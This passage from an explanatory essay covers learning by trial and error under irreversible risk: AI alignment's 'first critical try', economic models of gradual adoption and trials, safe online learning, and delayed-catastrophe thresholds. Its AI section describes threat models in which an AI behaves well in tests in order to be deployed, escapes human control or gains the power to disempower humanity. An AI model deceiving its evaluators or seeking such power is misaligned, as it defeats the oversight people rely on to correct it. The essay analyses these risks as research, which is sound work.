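Of the four arguments, only this one can count as strongly against a small experiment as against a large one. Anyone who makes it still has to explain why a particular experiment could start the process, and the answer will be different for a released virus, a sealed sample and a computer model of an epidemic. An objection to releasing the virus does not apply to studying how related viruses spread.

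### AI and the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combine several of these difficulties in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change their goals. In the second, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could kill everyone if it tried. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that researchers have to align an AI (roughly, give it goals that are safe for people) in the first period, and that the alignment then has to hold in the second, where they have had no opportunity to test it thoroughly.

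The supplement compares testing a weak AI to testing a candidate for dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would abuse absolute power, so you make him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out. The trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army behind him. Similarly, a weak AI doesn't have a realistic option of taking over, so researchers never see whether it would use one.

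Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it had such an option. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is a good test only if the AI's state during the test matches its state when the option is real. Assuming that the two match, they argue, relies on an untested theory of how the AI thinks. Its thinking is also likely to change as it becomes more capable or builds successors.

Weightlessness affected the Mars Observer space probe in a way that the engineers had not reproduced, but the probe could not have deliberately behaved well on the ground in order to get launched. A sufficiently capable AI with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well in tests so that it would be deployed. Its good behaviour could therefore be misleading as well as incomplete evidence.

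Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, examines what people mean when they say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". On a broad reading, critical tries are everywhere. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water trusts that it isn't poisoned and would learn nothing useful from being wrong, but this is no cause for alarm because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second attempt therefore does not show that the first is dangerous. Showing that requires a separate reason to think failure is reasonably likely.

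Carlsmith also distinguishes between being unable to learn from a fatal failure and being unable to learn enough beforehand. People got the Moon landing right the first time, largely by practising in situations that had lower stakes but were similar enough to be informative. They might likewise catch an AI in a failed attempt to take over, and learn from that. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about critical tries is a worry that this kind of practice will not work for AI, which is a claim about AI and does not follow from the loss being permanent.

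Whether there will be a critical try at all depends on how power is distributed. Carlsmith defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying, and distinguishes four forms of it:

- One AI agent could succeed alone.
- A group of agents could succeed by coordinating, and is able to coordinate.
- Many agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period, without coordinating.
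- Many agents would do so if they all sought power over a long period, again without coordinating.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever having this ability, and that they plausibly could. It is harder to prevent groups of agents from having it, because people may need some powerful agents to keep others in check, and those agents might join the others. When the danger builds up over a long period, people can partly rely on trial and error again. If two agents escape human control six months apart, people have a chance to deal with the first escape before the second.

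He adds that the ability to take over is a matter of degree, so there might be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Getting the first one right would not be enough. If 50 successive systems each carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 39%. If people learned enough along the way to reduce each system's risk to 1% divided by its place in the series (0.5% for the second, 0.33% for the third), the total would be about 4.4%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on how much people learn about the next system from each trial they survive.

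Yudkowsky's critics have often taken him to say that trial and error teaches nothing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused him of equivocating between having only one critical try and being unable to learn anything before it. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky rejects the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand. He argues that NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough. Without those lessons, Mars Observer would have failed sooner. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, does not claim that alignment would be beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

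The remaining disagreement is about how much of what we learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. How someone handles ten dollars is weak evidence of how they would handle a billion, since an intelligent thief would wait for the billion. In the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online forum post, one critic points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thinks the general argument fails to show that the change from weaker to stronger systems will matter, since not every change of conditions does. Both comparisons are fair within limits, but neither shows which of them AI resembles more.

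An alignment researcher in the same discussion expects plenty of evidence before any takeover. People will deploy a long series of AI systems, each slightly more capable and independent than the last. If harmful tendencies persist, the researcher expects increasingly large real-world failures, because a whole generation of systems seems unlikely to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. If disaster came anyway, it would be because people missed all of the many chances they had to prevent it.

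Others reply that fixing visible failures does not show whether the fix would work on a system that can take over. This is a good objection to treating earlier tests as proof, but the tests still have some value. For example, if methods of detecting deception kept failing on weak systems, that would be a strong reason not to rely on them for a powerful one, though success would be harder to interpret.

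One participant suggests that an ambitious AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected a more powerful rival to replace it. Nine times out of ten, people would survive the attempt and could learn from it. But the participant thinks a later system with a 95% chance would still be in a substantially new situation, because it would have much more to gain from trying.

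## The case for learning in small, bounded steps

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that supporters of a policy of preventing every error overlook the benefits it prevents. Under this policy, which he called "trial without error", nobody may try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. Hardly anything new could pass that test, so a society that applied it strictly would miss discoveries that reduce the dangers it already faces. In the Boston smallpox epidemic of 1721, about 2% of inoculated people died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally. A rule against any trial that might kill someone would have forbidden inoculation and left people with the larger risk.

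Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which is preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, which is coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He accepted that anticipation works when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. When they can't, they may spend heavily guarding against the wrong danger and have less left for the one that arrives.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar preference in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They therefore favour measures that limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, such as better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers, partly because that restriction would create single points of failure.

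One objection is that some errors are too harmful to risk. The inoculations that failed in 1721 killed individual patients, and the doctors survived to compare the death rates. But suppose a trial would save a million lives if it went well and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is eight million lives, about eight times the expected gain. Wildavsky is right that we lose something by forgoing trials, but we have to compare that loss with the worst the trial could do. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI does not carry this kind of risk, but they would have to show that about AI specifically, because the general case for resilience does not establish it.

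The objection does not rule out trials whose worst result is damaging but bounded. Several economists have modelled how quickly people should proceed with such trials.

### Gradual adoption while nothing goes wrong

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at some unknown time, after which using the technology will do more harm than good. Some sectors will be able to switch back, but others will be stuck with the technology and its damage.

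As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that the technology is safe. If μ₀ is the initial probability that it is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology produces the disaster, then after t quiet years the probability is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Suppose the initial probability that a technology is dangerous, μ₀, is 10%, and the disaster rate of a dangerous technology, λ, is 5% a year. A dangerous technology then has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of getting through 20 years without a disaster. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 would be dangerous, and about 37 of those would get through the 20 years, along with the 900 safe ones. The probability that a technology with this record is dangerous is therefore 37/937, or about 3.9%. Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety when disasters are rarer. If λ were 1% a year,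 the probability of danger after 20 years without a disaster would still be 8.3%.

The best policy is to switch a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman use for their numerical example, this happens when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are what the sector would produce with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The discount rate is ρ, the probability of being unable to switch back is η, and δ is the damage as a multiple of Q_N. The left side is the extra output now. On the right, μλη is the yearly probability of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back, and the bracket is the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

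Their example has a 20% initial probability of danger, a 5% yearly disaster rate and a 50% chance of getting stuck. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. Putting these figures into the rule gives the following path, as long as no disaster happens:

| Years | Probability of danger | Sectors switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched, if it grows 3.8% a year |
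| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and typically speeds up until it is nearly complete. Each time the probability of danger halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage, so later halvings bring in many more sectors than early ones. This acceleration requires the new technology to have a large enough growth advantage, and it depends on sectors differing in how much damage they would suffer. If they differ instead in how much they would gain, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

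The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the chance of getting stuck with the new technology. The planner also adopts a faster-growing technology more slowly in the long run, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

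Even the worst outcome in this model leaves the economy running, with damage of at most a few times a sector's output. The result therefore applies to serious disasters that people survive, and it does not show that gradual adoption would be a sensible approach to a risk of extinction.

In the table, if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, no sector uses it for the first ten years, yet the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 13%. This is because the model assumes that the disaster, if there is one, arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so learning does not depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they add that people may gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology has spread widely. They leave deliberate experimentation in a few sectors for later work.

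### When only use reveals the harm

Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between independent and dependent learning applies here. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls the first "lab learning" and builds a model of the second, "learning by doing". There are two periods. If x is the share of full adoption in the first period, a harmful technology reveals itself during that period with probability x. If it does not, the probability of harm falls from μ to

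μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

If the probability starts at 10%, reaching half of full adoption without any sign of harm lowers it to 5.3%. Without any adoption, it stays at 10% however long people wait.

Suppose, with invented figures, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and that a harmful technology also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Someone who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm was below 25%. Gans's payoffs then give these shares of adoption in the first period:

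| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |

At a 27% probability of harm, full adoption loses 0.08 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so people can withdraw it if it is and keep it if it is safe. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 in the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is therefore worthwhile up to a probability of 39%. The formula in the January 2024 manuscript gives a limit of 61%, but it appears to contain a sign error, because full adoption would lose 0.55 overall at 50%, which is below that limit.

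When adoption is irreversible, any part of the economy that adopts a harmful technology keeps suffering from it in the second period. An optimist at 20% therefore holds back, while a pessimist at 27%, who would not have adopted it without the chance to learn, tries it on a limited scale. Lab learning gives the pessimist no such reason to start. It either leaves first-period adoption unchanged or, when adoption is irreversible, gives the optimist a reason to wait. So the case for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on their assumption that people can learn about the technology without using it.

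When a possible harm is very large, learning by doing is acceptable only if that harm is very unlikely, even when adoption is reversible. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 0.1% without learning and 0.19% with it. Learning can at most double this limit because the calculation includes only one later period in which to use the lesson. A longer future would raise the limit further. But the calculation also assumes that people can end the damage by withdrawing the technology, which they cannot do after a catastrophe.

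The kind of learning available depends on the product. Gans thinks testing before release works when a product behaves in the laboratory as it will in the world, and gives drugs and building codes as examples. Such testing is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change behaviour more broadly after release.

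### Choosing between release and a trial

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which had not been peer reviewed as of May 2026, models a regulator that can also choose the size of a trial. In the model, AI benefits its users but may harm them and everyone else. The regulator can release a system to the whole population or to a limited number of users. In the second period, the regulator decides whether to approve or withdraw the system based on whatever it has learned.

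In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the best policy is to release the system immediately if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm to society, and otherwise to run a trial. They describe this as a threshold of uncertainty because harm in the model is the square of a quantity that is zero on average, so greater uncertainty about that quantity means greater expected harm. Immediate release loses no information, because giving the system to everyone is also the largest possible trial.

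When a trial is needed, its best size is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number of users at which the trial is certain to be informative. N is the population, and Λ compares the expected future value of the information with the present net cost of each extra test user. A smaller trial is informative with probability (m/κ)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, so a low α means that even a few users can reveal a lot.

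When the danger to users is greater, the best trial is smaller and less likely to be informative. Suppose N is a million, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. If Λ is 0.1, the best trial has 25,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. If the net harm to each user is ten times higher and the information is worth the same, Λ falls to 0.01, and the best trial has 250 users and a 5% chance of being informative.

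Such trials are useful under three assumptions of the model. First, the harm to society is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. Second, a limited sample can reveal something about the effect of full release. Third, the regulator can withdraw the system, which ends the harm. If the first release is irreversible, the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator can only allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. A released virus that spreads on its own would violate the first and third assumptions. The model also assumes that the harm observed in a trial is an accurate estimate on average, so it doesn't cover damage that regularly appears late.

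Guerreiro and colleagues prefer trials and approval to a tax on harm because developers may sincerely underestimate the danger and so expect to pay little tax. Their recent example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. It shows that a company may choose to start with a restricted release, but not that this release was informative enough or that Anthropic could have reversed all its effects.

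### Why ordinary learning guarantees fail

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, gives a more precise account of what can go wrong. In online learning, an agent makes decisions while it is still learning. Its regret is how far its performance falls short of a reference policy, such as the best available one. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per decision goes to zero as the number of decisions grows.

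That guarantee allows many mistakes. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions has an error rate of 0.1%, which may be fine for sorting email. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of surviving all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In some models, actions have no permanent effect. In others, the agent can always get back to where it was, or someone resets it at regular intervals. An agent protected in one of these ways can try everything and make up for its early losses later. Chen's learning agent relied on such resets.

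Without that protection, an unaided agent may have no good way to begin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. Trying an action would reveal the answer, but the agent could not then switch, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

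### Asking for help

An agent can also learn by asking a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. In a 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them, and when it asks for help, it sees only what the mentor would do. The aim is for the gap between its overall chance of survival and the mentor's to shrink to zero, while the agent asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

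Plaut and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about any other.

Suppose an agent faces a million decisions across 10,000 sections, and each mistake has a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average, and never more than 1 in 20,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. If it guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. Each mistake is a small, bounded step, but there are too many of them, and none helps the agent in the next section.

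The positive result adds assumptions that rule out such cases. Each situation is a point in a space with n dimensions, and:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows.
- Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations are "σ-smooth". Both dimensions measure how well the class can reproduce arbitrary patterns of actions. Situations are σ-smooth if, at every step, no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
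- "Local generalization" holds. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what the mentor's action for x would give by at most L times the distance between x and x′.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

Under these assumptions, the agent can mostly follow the policy it has learned. It asks the mentor for help at random moments, to improve that policy, and whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the number of decisions grows, the expected difference between the agent's and the mentor's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero. The share of decisions on which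 the agent asks for help also goes to zero, provided the situations do not become too spread out.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards, without resets, in a world where some changes are irreversible. With local generalization and standard assumptions about learnability, an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward per step while asking for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one.

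The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. In the 2025 version, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help after T steps falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving aside the other factors. If ten numbers describe each situation (n = 10), this term falls only to about half after a million steps and would take 10²² steps to reach a tenth. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might need far less help.

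Local generalization is also a demanding assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption may fail unless the agent represents the two spots as very different. That requires someone to know about the jump, or the agent to detect the difference in some other way.

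Reliance on a mentor is the biggest limitation of this approach for unprecedented catastrophes. The agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. A surgeon can supervise an AI surgeon because earlier surgeons learned from many operations, including some that killed patients. Nobody has such experience with a new technology that might end civilisation. Asking for help spreads knowledge without further accidents, but only once someone has acquired it.

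### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor and instead lets the agent abstain, or do nothing. Abstaining always has a value of 0, while acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining is therefore safe, but the agent learns only by acting.

The analysis assumes that acting is beneficial in one known situation, and that the value of acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there. It also assumes that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that noise in the rewards is rarely extreme, and that the agent knows L, the noise level and the number of decisions T.

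The agent then draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the known situation, divides it into small cells, and abstains outside it. Within a cell, it acts until the evidence shows that acting there does harm on average. If L is 1 and T is a million, the radius is about 13.8, so a single action in the region has an expected loss of not much more than 14. The agent can recover from a loss of that size over a million decisions. Its average regret compared with the best possible choices goes to zero as T grows.

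Two other results in the paper show why the agent has to start close to what it knows. If situations are on average infinitely far from the known one, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is at a distance of T, no method can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because acting even once might be ruinous and never acting might forgo a benefit at every step.

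Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable. An agent can make up for any loss if it has enough decisions left, which is not true of extinction. Their method lets an agent learn from tolerable errors and uses the limit L to define in advance which errors are tolerable.

### What a small step has to reveal

All these arguments for learning step by step work only if a step small enough to survive provides evidence about the next one. Gans assumes that harm becomes visible in proportion to use, and Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations carry similar risks. Even Acemoglu and Lensman, whose planner learns without taking any steps, assume that uneventful years before wide adoption are evidence about the years after it.

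Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would give a survivable warning in a small trial with probability w. If w is 90%, a trial without a warning lowers the probability of danger to 1.1%. If w is 10%, the same result lowers it only to 9.1%. If the danger begins only at a scale the trial does not reach, w is zero, and even a thousand such trials would leave the probability at 10%. Shrinking a trial to make it safer, as with the pilot project discussed earlier, may therefore also lower w.

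## Testing an unknown threshold when the damage comes late

Greenhouse gas in the air, water taken from a river and infections in an epidemic may all do moderate harm up to some threshold and set off a catastrophe beyond it. Often nobody knows where that threshold is. Economists who study unknown thresholds treat each new high as an experiment, even when nobody raised the level to learn anything. How much people learn from a new high depends on how soon the damage would appear.

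### When the damage comes at once

In August 1973 a zoologist found a previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in a Tennessee river that the almost finished Tellico dam was about to turn into a reservoir. The Supreme Court stopped the $100 million project to protect the fish. Congress later exempted the dam, and after it was completed in 1979 people found snail darters in other rivers. *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) uses this case to introduce a model of a river that supplies farms and factories but also supports a species. The species dies out as soon as the water falls below an unknown critical level.

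If the species is still alive at the lowest water level so far, the critical level must be lower. Any level down to that low is therefore safe for good, and only a fall below it carries any risk. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, apply the same reasoning to greenhouse gases, where the danger lies above the present level.

The best stopping point follows from a comparison between the gain from a small further rise and the expected damage. Let Q be the highest level so far, g(Q) the gain from one more unit, D(Q) the damage if a catastrophe happens, and h(Q) the hazard, which is the probability per unit that the next small rise crosses the threshold, given that Q is safe. The planner should go on while g(Q) is greater than h(Q) × D(Q) and stop where

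g(Q) = h(Q) × D(Q)

Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If level Q is safe, the threshold lies somewhere in the remaining 100 − Q units, so the hazard is 1/(100 − Q). Suppose also that each further unit is worth 20 and that a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 whenever it happens. At level 0, the expected loss from the next unit is 1,000/100 = 10, so the planner goes ahead. The expected loss rises to 14.3 at level 30 and to 20 at level 50, where it equals the value of the unit and the planner stops.

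A planner who starts from 0 and follows this policy has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe on the way. It is still the best policy, because the average gain from the rise is 750 (if the rise is too quick for discounting to matter) and the average loss is 500. With damage of 2,000 or more, the planner would not take even the first step. Tsur and Zemel reach the same conclusion for their river, where a large enough penalty for extinction rules out lowering the water any further.

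A planner who has reached 60 without a catastrophe should stay there. The added risk of going higher outweighs the benefit, but retreating to 50 would give up benefits without reducing the risk, since 60 has turned out to be safe. Tsur and Zemel find a range of levels where the planner should stay. For greenhouse gases, a planner inside the range should emit only as much as natural processes remove. Two planners with the same beliefs and preferences can therefore end up at different levels if they start at different levels.

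This kind of learning requires a fixed threshold. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, contrast it with collapses that a disease outbreak or bad weather could set off at any time. A lake that survived a low water level last summer may not survive the same level in a worse summer, so experience never proves a level safe. They also point out that, even with a fixed threshold, when the level is heading for a planned stopping point from the risky side, the best policy approaches that point more and more slowly without reaching it. If no catastrophe happens on the way, the planner never finds out whether the stopping point is safe.

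### The legacy of the past

Surviving a new level proves much less if the damage takes time to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026, forthcoming in *The Review of Economic Studies*), Liski and Salanié separate the moment when a level crosses the threshold and triggers a catastrophe from the moment when the catastrophe occurs. They compare the trigger to the first crack under a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back towards the shore before the ice breaks. Unlike the skater, their planner doesn't notice when the catastrophe is triggered.

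In their model the delay is random, and once a catastrophe has been triggered, it has the same probability of occurring each year until it occurs. They define the legacy of the past as the probability that past levels have triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet.

Suppose again that the threshold lies between 0 and 100, the level jumps from 0 to 30, and the mean delay is 20 years. Among 1,000 worlds that differ only in where the threshold lies and how long the delay lasts, the jump triggers a catastrophe in 300, so the legacy is immediately 30%. After 20 years the catastrophe is still pending in about 110 of those 300 worlds (a fraction e⁻¹). In the other 700 worlds the threshold is above 30, so the jump triggered nothing. Someone who has seen no catastrophe by then could be in any of these 810 worlds, so the legacy is 110/810, or 13.6%.

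The legacy depends on how the level reached 30 as well as on the level itself:

| Route from 0 to 30 | Worlds never triggered | Worlds with a catastrophe pending | Legacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One jump, just now | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Half 20 years ago, half just now | 700 | 205 | 22.7% |
| One unit a year for the past 30 years | 700 | 155 | 18.2% |
| One jump, 20 years ago | 700 | 110 | 13.6% |
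| One jump, 60 years ago | 700 | 15 | 2.1% |

The general formula counts worlds in the same way. Let F(S) be the prior probability that the threshold is no higher than S, M the highest level so far, T(S) the time when the level first passed S, and λ the yearly rate at which pending catastrophes occur (one divided by the mean delay, so 5% here). The probability that a catastrophe has been triggered but has not occurred by time t is

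A(t) = ∫ e^(−λ(t − T(S))) dF(S), taken over all S below M

Each threshold below M contributes its prior probability multiplied by the probability that the delay has lasted since the level passed it. The probability that the threshold lies above M is 1 − F(M). Together these make up all the ways of having seen no catastrophe, so the legacy is

π(t) = A(t) / (1 − F(M) + A(t))

For a single jump to 30 at time 0, the legacy is 0.3e^(−t/20) / (0.7 + 0.3e^(−t/20)), which has the same form as Acemoglu and Lensman's formula for the danger of a technology after t quiet years. Their probability falls whatever people do, but the legacy rises whenever the level reaches new highs fast enough. If the delay is zero, A(t) and the legacy are both zero, as in Tsur and Zemel's case.

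The learning rule can change policy considerably. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) compares two studies of the best tax on carbon emissions. Lemoine and Traeger used a threshold with immediate effects and a known upper limit. Each temperature reached without crossing the threshold is known to be safe, but the next increase is riskier because fewer possible thresholds remain, so the best tax grows faster than the economy. Gerlagh and Liski assumed that the yearly risk is either zero or some constant. Each year without damage then makes it more likely that the risk is zero, and the best tax grows more slowly than the economy.

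### When to stop and when to retreat

With a delay, the planner has two separate worries. A further rise might trigger a catastrophe that is not yet on its way, and it might also make a pending catastrophe worse. In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner who gradually raises the level and then stops for good does so where

g(Q) = λ/(λ + ρ) × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, and λ/(λ + ρ) is the present value of a loss of 1 that arrives after the random delay. With a mean delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 1.25%, this value is 0.8. The first term in the brackets is the expected damage from triggering a new catastrophe, which is possible only if none is pending. In the second term, D′(Q) is the extra damage that one more unit does if a catastrophe occurs at level Q. A legacy of 0 leaves only the first term, and a legacy of 1 leaves only the second.

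Liski and Salanié's two theorems depend on which of two levels, Q_E or Q_D, is lower. The planner would stop at Q_E if the legacy were 0, and would aim for Q_D if a catastrophe were certain to be pending. The more a lower level would reduce the damage, the lower Q_D is.

Under the first theorem, when Q_D is above Q_E, a planner who starts from a low level raises it steadily and stops between the two. The higher the legacy at that point, the higher the stopping level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If a catastrophe is probably coming and restraint would not make it milder, the planner might as well take the benefits until it arrives.

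In the earlier example, damage is fixed at 1,000, so D′(Q) is zero. With no legacy, the delay alone raises the stopping level from 50 to 60. Suppose two planners are both at level 50 and can raise it by at most half a unit a year. The first inherited a level that had been at 50 for centuries, so the legacy is close to zero. The second inherited a sudden jump to 50, so the legacy is 50%. Solving the condition numerically gives a stopping level of about 68 for the first planner and about 74 for the second.

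Liski and Salanié find a more extreme result for a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions beyond which a catastrophe follows. If restraint does little to soften the damage and the legacy of past emissions exceeds a critical level, the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate until the catastrophe occurs. The planner then triggers it for certain, unless past emissions already have.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which a lower level would greatly reduce the damage. The planner may then lower the level first and raise it again later. Suppose that damage in the example is 1,000 + 100Q. With no legacy, the planner would stop at 12. Now suppose the level has just jumped to 30, creating a legacy of 30%. The chance that a catastrophe occurs in the next year is 30% × 5% = 1.5%. Lowering the level by one unit for that year reduces expected damage by 100 × 1.5% = 1.5. It also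 postpones a benefit worth 20 by a year, a loss of 0.25, and there is a 1.5% chance that the planner never gets the benefit back, an expected loss of another 0.3. The total loss of 0.55 is smaller than the 1.5 reduction in damage, so the planner does better to lower the level.

As quiet years pass, the saving shrinks. In this example it no longer covers the cost once the legacy falls below 6.25%, which takes about 37 years. The planner retreats at first, starts rising again before that point, and returns to 30 after it. The planner doesn't go above 30, because that would be a new experiment at a level where the losses from experimenting exceed the gains. If the jump to 30 had happened 60 years ago, the legacy would be only 2.1%, and the planner would stay at 30.

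(The March 2026 version of Liski and Salanié's paper gives a formula for this carbon-budget case that puts the cut-off at 25% instead of 6.25%. That looks like the right test for a permanent cut, but a temporary one is worthwhile at lower legacies.)

Liski and Salanié illustrate both theorems with simulated epidemics in which too many infections may cause the health system to break down. A planner who prioritizes the economy lets infections rise to 50 if there is no legacy, and this limit rises towards 110 as the legacy approaches 1. A planner who prioritizes saving lives, and who starts with 230 infections, imposes a complete lockdown and relaxes it gradually as time passes without a breakdown. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer, but infections eventually return to 230 whatever the legacy.

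A retreat to a lower level is meant to limit the damage during the years when the catastrophe is most likely to occur. Unlike waiting for the sake of option value, it gives the planner no more information than holding the level constant would.

### Fatalism and extinction

Extinction seems to fall under the first theorem, because lower pollution on the day everyone dies would not reduce the loss. The theorem then appears to imply that humanity should be less careful the more likely it is to have already doomed itself.

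This is partly true, because restraint is pointless when it changes neither the probability of the disaster nor its severity. In an example from Li and colleagues, people facing an asteroid that nobody can deflect would tend to consume more before it hits. Tsur and Zemel likewise find that if the yearly chance of collapse is the same at every level, the size of the penalty has no effect on where a planner should stop.

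But a legacy of 30% or even 90% doesn't put humanity in that position, because there is still a chance that nothing has been triggered. When the possible loss is very large, that chance is worth protecting. In the example of the 1,000 worlds and the jump to 30, the next unit crosses the threshold in 10 of the original worlds. At most 1,000 worlds have survived, so the chance that this unit triggers a new catastrophe is at least 1%. After discounting for the delay, the expected loss is at least 0.8 × 1% of the damage. If the damage is more than 2,500, this exceeds the gain of 20, and another step can't be justified, however humanity reached 30.

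A different prior could produce a higher legacy at the same level, and with damage fixed, a higher legacy always weakens the case for restraint. But if the damage is a million and the hazard is still 1/70 per unit, another step is worthwhile only if the legacy is above 99.8%. For larger losses, the required legacy is even closer to 100%. For extinction, a higher legacy therefore has too little effect to matter unless people are nearly certain that they are doomed.

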